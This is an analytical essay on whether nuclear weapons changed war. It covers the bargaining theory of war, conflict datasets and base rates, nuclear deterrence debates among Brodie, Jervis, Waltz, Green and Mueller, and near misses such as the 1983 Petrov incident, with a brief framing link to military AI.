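# Did nuclear weapons change war, and what does the record suggest about AI and conflict?

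## What would it mean for a weapon to change war, and how could anyone tell?

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no state has exploded one in war since, though nine now own them. The great powers, the few states with the strongest military reach, have not fought a general war with one another in those eight decades, which historians call the long peace. Some scholars credit nuclear weapons for this peace. Others credit something else, or doubt that eighty years proves much, since wars on the scale of the two world wars were never frequent. The dispute is also useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces are now adopting, because nuclear weapons are a well-documented case of a technology that people expected to change everything about war.

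The long peace covers only the great powers. Eight armed conflicts between states took place in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly summary, *UCDP* (2026). One was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. The count does not settle whether nuclear weapons changed war, because it includes any conflict that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, so a border clash and a world war would each add one. The claim that a weapon changed war may mean that it changed the chance of war, the size of wars or the way people fight them, and evidence for one of those is not evidence for the others.

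### Nature and character

When military writers discuss whether technology changes war, they typically separate war's nature from its character, a distinction they usually credit to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* came out in 1832. *Understanding War’s Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* (Mewett, 2014) gives the usual modern version. War's nature is what makes it war: it is violent, each side reacts to the other, and people fight it for political ends. Its character is the form it takes in a particular time and place, which depends on technology, law, culture and the organisation of armies and states. On this view, a new weapon can change war's character but never its nature.

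The distinction between war's nature and its character is useful vocabulary, but it is not a testable claim about the world, because a conflict without violence or politics would not count as war, and so no weapon could ever produce a counterexample. *Dueling Natures* (Echevarria, 2008) traces the distinction to a quarrel inside the American military in the 1990s. Enthusiasts for a "Revolution in Military Affairs", many of them air-power advocates, claimed that information technology would lift the fog of war and turn war into a reliable, low-risk tool of policy. Advocates of land and sea power replied that war's nature never changes and that the country still needed large reserves. The formula that technology changes war's character but not its nature let both camps keep their positions. Echevarria considers this compromise illusory, partly because English dictionaries hardly distinguish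 the two words.

Clausewitz also thought that the nature of war could change. Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, points to two documents drafted in 1812 and 1813 in which Clausewitz wrote that it had changed, and to a chapter of *On War* that describes it as composite and variable. Clausewitz attributed the change to the French Revolution, which drew whole populations into the fighting, so his example of a deep change came from politics rather than a weapon. He also overstated the change by dismissing the wars before 1789 as half-hearted, although Frederick the Great's history of the Seven Years' War, which was available to him, put its battle deaths at about 853,000. If Clausewitz could misjudge how far war had changed, it is better to count than to rely on impressions.

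### Claims that evidence could refute

A claim that war has been "transformed" needs a version that could turn out false. There are at least five.

| What might change | What to look at | If nothing changed | If the weapon changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Wars that start per year | Wars keep starting at the old average rate | The rate moves after the weapon appears, and stays there |
| Size | Battle deaths per war | Small and huge wars keep their old proportions | Huge wars become rarer, or commoner, relative to small ones |
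| Participants | Which states fight, and against whom | Pairs of owners fight as often as similar pairs without the weapon | Owners avoid war with each other, or fight only weaker states |
| Conduct | Aims, targets and limits | Owners fight for the same aims, with the same restraint | Owners limit their aims, spare some targets or hold forces back |
| Causes | Why the states failed to settle | The same kinds of dispute lead to war as before | Some old causes stop producing wars, or new ones appear |

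A break in the frequency or size of wars is harder to spot than the table suggests. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, describes what "no change" would look like. If wars start at random at a constant average rate, some decades will have many and others hardly any. Changes in size are even harder to spot because war sizes appear to follow a power law, a pattern in which most cases are small and a few are enormous. Long runs of modest wars are therefore normal, even if a far larger one eventually follows. The 95 interstate wars that Clauset studied, from 1823 to 2003, ranged from 1,000 battle deaths to more than 16.6 million. With this much variation, a quiet half-century can happen by chance.

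The choice of denominator can also create a trend. Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could have fought. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so if the number of states grew from fifty to two hundred while the number of wars stayed constant, the world would look about sixteen times more peaceful. Dividing deaths by world population has a similar effect, since population has grown so much over two centuries. Clauset objects that each method assumes something about how wars arise. Dividing by world population, he argues, amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Deaths per head may still be the right measure of how likely a person is to die in war, but that is a different question from whether states have become less warlike.

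The measures can also move in opposite directions. A weapon that halved the number of wars but made each one four times as deadly would double the total deaths, so people could call it a success or a disaster depending on whether they counted wars or deaths.

Even a clear break in 1945 would not by itself show that nuclear weapons caused it, because much else changed that year. The participants row is more helpful, because if nuclear weapons are the cause, the change should be strongest among the states that own them.

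### War as failed bargaining

Counting wars does not explain why a weapon would make them more or less likely. That requires a theory of why wars happen, and a common starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon asks why the two sides don't agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce, since both would then avoid the losses of war.

In his example, two states bargain over $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Neither will accept less than $30, but many splits give both more than that, and both prefer any of these to war. In general, let state A win a war with probability *p*, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs as shares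 of the prize. Both prefer peace to war at any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of that range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which does not depend on the balance of power. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, the settlements both sides would accept shift from $30–70 for A to $60–100, but the range is still $40 wide. So if both sides can see that a weapon has made one of them stronger, the terms of a settlement change, but war need not follow. A weapon that raises the costs of fighting widens the range. This is the simplest form of the case for nuclear peace, at least where both sides could still retaliate after being attacked (a secure second strike).

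Fearon reaches this conclusion by assuming that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the prize. He thinks they usually can, because even if they cannot split the prize itself, one state can compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even over indivisible issues, so indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war.

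If the range always exists, rational states go to war only when they cannot find a deal within it or cannot trust each other to keep one. Private information can keep them from finding a deal. Suppose each state in the example is sure that it would win. War then looks worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 prize can give both that much. Less overconfidence can also rule out a deal. If each side puts its chances at 70%, each wants at least $50, so only an even split is acceptable to both. At 75%, each wants at least $55, so no split is.

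Two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree in this way only if one knows something the other does not. The better-informed government could share what it knows, but every state gains by exaggerating its strength, so the other has no reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russia repeatedly refused Japanese offers over Korea and Manchuria because the Tsar's advisers thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians would have dismissed a claim of strength, and proving it would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. Fearon also showed that in a simple game, where one state makes a single demand and the other accepts it or fights, letting the second state talk first changes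 neither the demand nor the risk of war.

In a commitment problem, both sides can see a good settlement, but one of them would break it later. First-strike advantages can create this problem. If whichever state attacks first wins three times out of four, attacking first is worth $55 to each. Each would then need at least $55 to leave the other alone, and again the prize is too small to give both what they need. A settlement is unsafe whenever striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. Fearon doubts that any real case has been so extreme. European leaders in 1914 believed in large first-strike advantages, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

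Shifts in power are the other source, and probably the more important one. In a modified version of the example, the prize pays $100 every year and both states value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth $1,000. State B has an even chance of winning a war now, at a cost of $100, but from next year its chance will be only 20%. If B fights now, it expects half of $1,000 less $100, or $400. If it keeps the peace, A can offer it at most all of this year's $100. From next year on, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting at 20%, which is $100 in total, or $90 in today's terms. Peace is therefore worth at most $190 to B, while a preventive attack is worth $400. A would promise to be generous later to avoid the attack, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

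Here B fears the bad peace it will have to accept more than an attack by A. Fearon reads German policy in 1914 partly this way, since German leaders saw Russian power growing and expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans. Territory can cause the same problem when it is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected him to use them to extract more, and a war followed that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell traces all these commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

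Fearon admits that the model leaves a lot out. Leaders can be irrational, or can gain from a war while others suffer the losses. His evidence also has a gap. If private information about military strength matters as much as the theory allows, a government that meets unexpected firmness in a crisis should sometimes conclude that its opponent is stronger than it had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. Still, the model provides specific things to check under "causes", the vaguest row of the table. A weapon may increase the losses from fighting, make strength harder to judge, reward the side that strikes first or shift power quickly. It may also do several of these at once, with opposing effects on the likelihood of war.

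### What the datasets count

Four collections supply most of the numbers. The Correlates of War (COW) project, founded by J. David Singer and Melvin Small, lists wars by the rules set out in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* dataset covers lesser confrontations. The Uppsala programme covers armed conflict since 1946. The International Crisis Behavior project records crises as leaders experienced them, whether or not they led to fighting. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* gives its definition of a crisis, which comes from Brecher and Wilkenfeld (1990).

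| Collection | Years | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| COW interstate wars | 1816–2007 | Sustained combat between the armed forces of states, with at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months |
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | 1816–2014 | A threat, display or use of force by one state against another |
| Uppsala (UCDP) | 1946–2025 | At least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year; a "war" has at least 1,000 |
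| International Crisis Behavior | 1918–2021 | Top leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high chance of fighting |

None of these covers both the century before 1945 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Uppsala figures are the most current, but they include no years before nuclear weapons existed, so they can't be used to compare war before and after. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) covers the earlier century, but its main list of interstate wars stops in 2007. A companion file, which splits wars into dyads (pairs of opposing states) and has one record per pair per year, reaches 2010.

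The COW war list has other problems. It measures a war's size only by military deaths, so a weapon that killed mainly civilians, as the bombs of 1945 did, would barely register. A state counts as a participant if it lost at least 100 soldiers or sent at least 1,000 into active combat, so the list can omit small contingents. The documentation of peacesciencer's *cow_war_inter*, a copy of the list packaged for statistical software, warns against trusting it uncritically because many death figures are missing and ten wars have totals of exactly 1,000 or 1,001, which looks like someone rounding up to the threshold.

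The number of interstate wars also depends on who counts as a state. A European army's war against an African or Asian kingdom enters the interstate list only if the project recognises the kingdom as a member of the international system. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, searched British and French archives for treaties and added a number of polities that the list had left out. Noonan and Teorell (2023), in *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0*, merged several war lists for 1816 to 1945 and greatly widened the coverage of non-Western states. If the standard list misses nineteenth-century interstate wars, the world before 1945 was more warlike than the list shows, and any later decline was larger.

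The disputes data have the opposite weakness, a very low threshold for inclusion. A research team at the University of Alabama identified cases that were included because a government protested over the treatment of private citizens, with no military action between the states. Incident-level records, which show who did what to whom, begin only in 1993. For earlier disputes with several participants, researchers must either study the history or assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other. The project does correct errors in its data. For one update, it reviewed queries about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them. But studies that used different versions may not have used quite the same cases.

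Uppsala's death counts are estimates, and the published totals vary. The university's summary put deaths from organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), an overview based on Uppsala's data, gives more than 255,000. Crisis data depend on judging what leaders perceived, which is hard to establish from archives, especially for secretive governments. They are most useful for checking findings from the disputes data. *Dyadic Processes and International Crises* compares 766 pairs of crisis opponents with the disputes data and finds that conflicts meeting both definitions are significantly more severe than those meeting only one. A finding about nuclear weapons that holds for disputes in general but disappears among serious crises would be suspect.

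### Who has nuclear weapons, and since when

Any comparison between states with and without nuclear weapons also has to date when each nuclear state acquired them. For most of these states, the date of the first test is adequate.

| State | Usual date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
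| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | About 1967 | Outside estimates; Israel neither confirms nor denies |
| India | 1974 or 1998 | A "peaceful" explosion in 1974, weapons tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s or 1998 | Probable ability to build a bomb, then tests |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test |

South Africa built a handful of nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory after 1991 and sent them to Russia.

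The uncertain dates matter because so few states have had nuclear weapons. If Israel had the bomb by 1967, then Egypt and Syria attacked a nuclear-armed state in 1973, which is an apparent failure of deterrence. If a state counts as nuclear only after a declared test, that war isn't evidence about nuclear deterrence. Whether the crises between India and Pakistan before 1998 count as nuclear also depends on which dates are used.

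### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. It gives a starting estimate for a new case, before anyone considers what is special about that case. If 3 of the last 100 flights on a route arrived more than an hour late, 3% is a sensible first guess for the chance that tomorrow's flight will do the same. A forecast of snow would be a reason to raise it.

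The arithmetic is just as easy for wars, but choosing the reference class is much harder. Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold met by the top quarter of the wars on his list. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or about 16 per hundred years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or about 8 per hundred years. The rate for the whole period is about 13. A forecaster estimating the chance of another large war can defend any of these rates, and the highest is about double the lowest. Using only the later years assumes that something changed around 1945, which is the point in dispute.

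## Why might nuclear weapons prevent war, and what else could explain the peace?

The best-known argument that something changed around 1945 is the theory of the nuclear revolution. It holds that when two states could each devastate the other even after a surprise attack, neither can win a major war, so neither will start one. In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner had already suggested that fear of atomic strikes might make statesmen determined to avoid war. Strategists spent the next four decades working out why that might be so and what arsenals it would require.

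### From the bomb to caution

Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, gave an early and influential version of the argument. He thought the bomb was new more for its speed than for its violence. Air forces could already destroy a city with TNT and incendiaries, but only through a long campaign, which gave the defender time to shoot down the bombers. If air defences shoot down a tenth of the attackers on every raid, about 96% of the original bombers are gone after thirty raids. But if each bomber carries an atomic bomb, the nine in ten that get through on the first raid may be enough to destroy the city. Brodie saw no good reason to expect a specific defence against the bomb, and he doubted that shelters or evacuation would save many people in the cities.

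Many of the scientists who built the bomb concluded that it favoured aggressors, and J. Robert Oppenheimer said so publicly. Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation, since a state that destroys its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own has gained very little. He thought a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack, and that it would not matter much which side had more bombs. In his view, the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them.

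Brodie thought that a state that could use the bomb without suffering the same in return would have more reason to attack than before, and he considered a secret monopoly one of the worst situations imaginable. So he wanted the United States to make sure it could still strike back after an attack. The theory that nuclear weapons prevent war depends on both sides having this ability, known as a secure second strike.

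Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that an all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off than if they had given in. Britain and France, by contrast, ended the Second World War worse off than before it but better off than if they had given in to Hitler, so they won in at least that weaker sense. Jervis added that governments in a war of attrition can stop and negotiate when their losses become intolerable, whereas most of the losses in a nuclear war might come within hours or days. Since a limited clash could set off such a war without either side wanting it, leaders have reason to avoid limited clashes too. He allowed that war could still come through accident or irrationality, or because a government thought the alternative was even worse.

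Kenneth Waltz, the theory's most optimistic proponent, called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that let their owners be secure at reasonable cost (*Nuclear myths and political realities*, 1990). In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Scott Sagan, he argued that the spread of the bomb might make the world more peaceful by making war more destructive, while Sagan expected the opposite. Waltz also worried less than Jervis about the consequences if deterrence failed. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate in The National Interest, he thought that a few well-chosen warheads would probably bring both sides to their senses.

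In the bargaining model, a high enough cost of war makes any peaceful split better than fighting for both states. If war in Fearon's $100 example cost each state $1,000 instead of $20, a state with an even chance of winning would expect $50 − $1,000 = −$950 from fighting, which is worse than a split that leaves it with nothing.

That makes a peaceful deal easy to find, but it doesn't settle who gets what. If each state would rather give up the whole $100 than fight, neither can credibly threaten to fight over $20. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a state can still take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody would choose. With these numbers, pressing for another $20 makes sense only if the chance of all-out war stays below about 2%, even assuming the other side always gives way when war doesn't break out. Theorists of the nuclear revolution usually add that states care more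 about keeping what they have than about gaining something new, so the defender will accept more risk and a sensible challenger will leave the defender alone.

The theory also applies to Fearon's reasons why rational states fight. If both arsenals can survive an attack, striking first gains little, and a rival's growth is less frightening because even a richer or better-equipped rival could not win. But before both sides have such arsenals, the effect may be the reverse. A state about to acquire nuclear weapons is about to become much stronger very quickly, which gives its enemies a motive to attack preventively while they still can. Nuclear weapons also make private information about military strength matter less and private information about resolve matter more, and resolve is very easy to exaggerate.

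The theory that nuclear weapons make victory impossible predicts more than the absence of major war. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books critical of the theory, explains that it also predicts nuclear states will stop racing for more weapons, lose interest in strategic territory, worry less about allies and rarely provoke crises. Critics have mostly disputed these other predictions. All four books accept that nuclear weapons make major war between nuclear states less likely.

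### The stability-instability paradox

If all-out war is too destructive for anyone to choose, a state may feel free to start a small one. Glenn Snyder set out this problem, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. If neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, each has less reason to hold back from conventional war or even from limited use of nuclear weapons. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1958, President Eisenhower had mentioned a suggestion that mutual deterrence was an umbrella under which states could fight small wars, even in Europe, but he was sceptical of it. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping later warned that conventional war remained possible because perhaps nobody would dare to use nuclear weapons.

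Jervis and Charles Glaser, another defender of the theory, disagreed. They thought a small war would remain dangerous because it might grow even if neither side wanted it to. The disagreement is about how likely that escalation is. If a state could gain $20 from a border raid and all-out war would again cost it $1,000, the raid is worth about $19 when the chance of escalation to all-out war is 0.1%, but about −$31 when the chance is 5%. The theory can therefore predict either more or fewer small conflicts between nuclear states.

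This flexibility makes the paradox subtle, but also hard to test. Anyone can explain a clash afterwards by saying that leaders thought escalation unlikely, and explain a quiet border by saying that they feared it. *Just Like Yesterday?* does this for the Kargil War of 1999, the only war between two nuclear-armed states on the Correlates of War list. It cites Mark Bell and Julia MacDonald, who argue that the location of the fighting, India's system for controlling its weapons and clear lines of communication kept the danger low. They may be right, but unless someone estimates the danger before the outcome is known, the paradox can explain almost any number of small wars.

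The argument also assumes that leaders have imperfect control over their forces. If their control were perfect, a conventional war would be safe to start, because nobody would choose the suicide of escalating to nuclear war. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, one of the critics, objects that if the danger of losing control restrains leaders in a crisis, it should also threaten the peace on an ordinary day. *Just Like Yesterday?* answers that the danger varies. In quiet times, forces are on low alert and leaders know little about their military procedures. In a crisis, both sides ready their weapons, unfamiliar systems start to interact, and leaders discover how much could go wrong. On this account, nuclear states will still get into crises, but they will back away as war comes closer.

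### Did the superpowers believe that neither could win?

During the Cold War, both superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than they needed to destroy each other's cities. This is the central puzzle of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The puzzle, as a review in *Providence* (2020) summarised it, is why countries with nuclear weapons keep competing as though they were in danger if those weapons make them safe from attack.

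They answer that second-strike forces were never permanently secure. Weapons become more accurate and sensors improve, so an arsenal that could survive an attack in one decade may not survive one in the next. They point to the small Soviet force of the 1950s, which made an American attack less likely in peacetime because even a small risk of retaliation was frightening. Once a war had begun, however, the United States would have had a strong motive to destroy that force before the Soviet Union could use it. A small arsenal might therefore make war less likely but make any war that did happen much worse for the arsenal's owner.

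Green's book, *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), uses declassified documents to follow American policy from 1969 to 1979. The arms competition continued in those years even though both sides appeared to have secure second-strike forces, which should have slowed it. The United States invested heavily in weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which it would not have needed just to retaliate against cities. It also became much better at tracking Soviet submarines than the public knew. A 1974 presidential directive called for limited nuclear attacks that would spare Soviet cities at first, so that the United States could use the threat to them as leverage. In arms-control talks, American negotiators tried to limit the number of missiles because they expected the Soviet Union to do well in a race to build more. They avoided limits in areas where the United States led, such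 as missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each one at a different target.

In his summary for *Book Review Roundtable*, a debate introduced by Mahnken, Green explains why rational leaders would want all this. Each side may sincerely believe that it is defending the status quo, as both did over Berlin, so the defender's supposed advantage does not settle who will back down. Technology might give one side a way out of the stalemate. A government that wrongly believes it could win will also take more risks in a crisis than one that correctly believes nobody could, so its beliefs are themselves a military problem for the other side. American officials did worry about this. A 1975 intelligence estimate said that Soviet leaders probably expected their shelters to preserve enough officials to keep the country going.

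Defenders of the theory used to blame the arms race on generals, defence contractors and their friends in Congress. Green finds that civilian leaders often wanted the more competitive policies and that the armed forces resisted them. In a review of Green's book, Sagan says he thinks this overstates how much civilians controlled what happened. He notes that military planners defined a "city" in a way that would have let strikes meant to spare Soviet cities obliterate them anyway. Green accepts this but argues that it supports his view, because the military was obstructing a plan for limited war and keeping something closer to all-or-nothing retaliation.

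Sagan's more important objection is that Waltz, Jervis and Glaser were giving governments advice, and often complained that it wasn't followed. Green replies that advice also implies a prediction. If the advice was correct, only some kind of irrationality can explain why governments ignored it, and he believes he has found rational motives instead. D'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, draws a different defence from Jervis's work. When officials only imagine fighting a nuclear war, and neither side is much safer than the other, they are left to compete mostly over beliefs and symbols. That could explain a race for weapons that would have made no difference in a war.

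Green's reply to Sagan is persuasive on the arms race. The theory's prediction that competition would fade has held up poorly. *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, in War on the Rocks, points out that governments also kept worrying about new nuclear states. American leaders spent decades trying to stop the spread of weapons that, according to the theory, should have made other countries cautious. The record is more mixed outside the United States, since British and French policy has been closer to the theory.

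But an arms race isn't a war, and Green does not think the United States ever escaped the stalemate, although he says it came close. Jasen Castillo, another of his reviewers, accepts that American forces could have greatly reduced the damage from Soviet retaliation, but adds that even studies of limited attacks projected tens of millions of casualties on each side. A president who could save half the country's cities would still have had an excellent reason not to fight. Brodie's argument requires only a good chance of retaliation, and the critics' evidence weakens that claim much less than it weakens the idea of a permanent and mutually recognised stalemate. Brodie's claim would also explain the arms race fairly well, since governments that fear war but doubt their deterrent will buy more weapons.

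### Would the peace have come anyway?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, John Mueller (1988) argues that the bomb can be credited with preventing a third world war only if there would otherwise have been one. He doubts this assumption, which the other critics accept. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The First World War had also been terrible and had not prevented a second, but Mueller thinks the difference was who was strong enough to start one. In the 1930s some powerful states wanted to expand by conquest. After 1945 the only two states capable of starting a world war were the chief victors of the last one, and both were fairly content with what they held. Soviet ideology also favoured revolution and subversion over invasion.

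Mueller questions the usual reply that only the American bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. He asks whether Stalin wanted Western Europe enough to take risks for it, and whether the Soviet army could have seized it quickly. Even Brodie, writing in 1966, found it hard to see what the Soviet Union would gain. After a successful invasion, the United States could still have mobilized for war as it had after 1941. During World War II, American industrial output rose by 15% a year, and the country finished with more than $90 billion in surplus war goods, compared with a national budget of about $60 billion for 1946. Stalin knew about this capacity at first hand, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food per Soviet soldier for every day of the war.

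Mueller argues that fear of escalation kept the peace, and that fear of escalation to a conventional world war would have been enough. He compares a conventional world war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth. The higher fall is more frightening, but people who are reasonably happy with life won't do either.

Jervis answers that a country can survive a major conventional war, and may even win it. The Second World War destroyed the German and Japanese regimes, but most Germans and Japanese survived, and many later prospered. The Allies were not destroyed. An ambitious government can therefore hope to win a conventional war, and even to win quickly, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel did in 1967. Many American officials thought for years that the Soviet Union could conquer Western Europe without heavy losses. If it had, Jervis suggests, the United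 States might have made peace rather than fight another war like the Second World War.

Mueller and Jervis both think leaders avoid wars they expect to grow out of control. Mueller also says that the governments that started the world wars expected to avoid a long war of attrition. This evidence supports Jervis, because the prospect of a long conventional war deters only governments that expect one, and governments have persuaded themselves before that a war would be short. It is harder to believe in an easy victory over a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. Mueller is probably right, though, that the bomb was not needed to stop a Soviet invasion in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union was exhausted and had suffered a famine in Ukraine.

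Contentment and memories of war should also fade. Few people now remember the Second World War, and Russia is plainly not content with its 1991 borders. It invaded Ukraine in 2022 but has not attacked the NATO members that arm Ukraine. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, takes this as a sign that nuclear states still fear cornering one another, but NATO's stronger conventional forces could equally have deterred Russia. In Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), Mueller repeated that a third world war would not have happened even without nuclear weapons.

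### Other explanations

Trade can make war expensive even without nuclear weapons, because countries lose customers and suppliers when they fight. This explanation fits the peace in Western Europe, and trade may have restrained the United States and China in recent decades. It does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other during the Cold War, since they traded very little. Trade also failed to prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914, though they were major trading partners.

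Democracy is a better-supported explanation, since established democracies have rarely if ever gone to war with one another. It could explain why France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States have stayed at peace with one another since 1945, which is a large part of the long peace and a remarkable change from the previous century. It does not explain why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union.

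International institutions are also a weak explanation for the peace between the superpowers. European integration bound France and West Germany together and may have helped make war between them unthinkable. But the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any action by the UN Security Council, so the UN could not have stopped them from fighting each other. It did give them a place to talk, and it may have helped with smaller wars.

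The norm against conquest covers more of the world. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory, and outright annexation has become much less common since 1945. The norm could explain why many weak states have survived beside strong ones. But Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the norm does less to prevent wars fought for reasons other than territory. The superpowers could have gone to war over Berlin or Cuba without either wanting to annex the other's land. The norm may also be partly a result of the long peace, since borders are easier to respect when the strongest states are not fighting over them.

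Bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states, does apply to the superpowers. Waltz argued in the 1970s that two such states can watch each other closely and need not fear that a change of allies will ruin them. Viner had thought the same arrangement dangerous in 1945, because each state would know exactly whom to fear. The theory's main problem is that the great powers still did not fight one another after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Jervis notes that Waltz himself had begun to put more weight on nuclear weapons by 1981.

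Alliances may have done much to keep the peace in Europe and East Asia. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to rebuild the armed forces that had frightened their neighbours, and an attack on one NATO member risked war with all of them. In 1914, however, alliances helped turn a Balkan crisis into a world war. The effect of the post-war alliances is also hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, because the American promise to defend Europe rested heavily on nuclear threats. Castillo suspects that the arms race would have been much less intense without this promise.

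Trade, democracy and institutions are best at explaining peace between countries that already got on fairly well. They explain little about the pairs of enemies that worried people most: the United States and the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union and China, and the United States and China. In those cases there are fewer alternatives to nuclear weapons as an explanation, but the evidence is still thin. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, before China had the bomb, and the two countries have not fought a war since. But they also avoided one in the eleven years between the Korean armistice and China's first nuclear test. Nuclear weapons did not stop Soviet and Chinese troops from fighting on their border in 1969, when both countries had them, though the clashes stopped well short of a major war, as deterrence theory would predict.

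### Two near misses

Another possibility is that nuclear weapons made war more dangerous and the world was lucky. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. President Kennedy said, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." During the same crisis, the United States test-launched an intercontinental missile because the test was already scheduled.

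The Cuban crisis can be used as evidence that deterrence works or that peace depended on luck. Sagan treats incidents like those in the crisis as proof that complicated organisations will sometimes fail, however badly their leaders want them to succeed. *Just Like Yesterday?* treats them as part of how deterrence works. Unpleasant surprises made Kennedy and his advisers more anxious to end the crisis, and the settlement was, as Jervis says, more of a compromise than an American victory. Both readings can be correct, since fear may have pushed the leaders towards a deal even though it was luck that no pilot fired first.

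The incident of 26 September 1983 is harder to fit into the more comforting account. A Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Relations between the superpowers were very poor that month because a Soviet fighter had recently shot down a Korean airliner, but there was no direct confrontation over which leaders could make concessions, and fear of escalation can't restrain leaders who don't know that anything is happening.

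Petrov's job was to report an attack, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have believed a different report or ordered a launch, so we can't say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The lack of a crisis may also have helped, since an attack would have been more plausible during a confrontation. Still, the incident shows that the absence of nuclear war depended partly on individual judgement and reliable equipment, neither of which the theory can guarantee.

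Eighty years without a nuclear war do not rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the probability of getting through eighty years would have been 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. At 2% a year it would have been about 20%, and at 5% less than 2%. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk of 1%. This matters when judging whether nuclear weapons were worth having, because they could have prevented several conventional wars while still risking something far worse than all of those wars together.

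### What the data could show

These explanations overlap, and several may be true together. They do lead to different expectations about which states should avoid war, and when.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Major war disappears between two nuclear states once both could retaliate after an attack | Such pairs fight major wars as often as similar pairs without the weapons |
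| Any nuclear arsenal | The same change, but as soon as both have a few usable weapons | Major wars continue until both arsenals are large and hard to destroy |
| Stability-instability paradox | Nuclear pairs have fewer major wars but more small clashes | Small clashes are no more common than in similar pairs |
| Mueller's irrelevance argument | Developed states stop fighting one another with or without the bomb | Developed states without the bomb keep fighting major wars |
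| Trade or democracy | Peace follows trade or shared democracy, and nuclear weapons add nothing | Hostile nuclear pairs with neither also avoid major war |
| Bipolarity | The risk of great-power war rises after 1991 | The peace continues much as before |
| Luck | Wars start at the old rate, with some long quiet spells | The quiet lasts longer than the old rate could plausibly produce |

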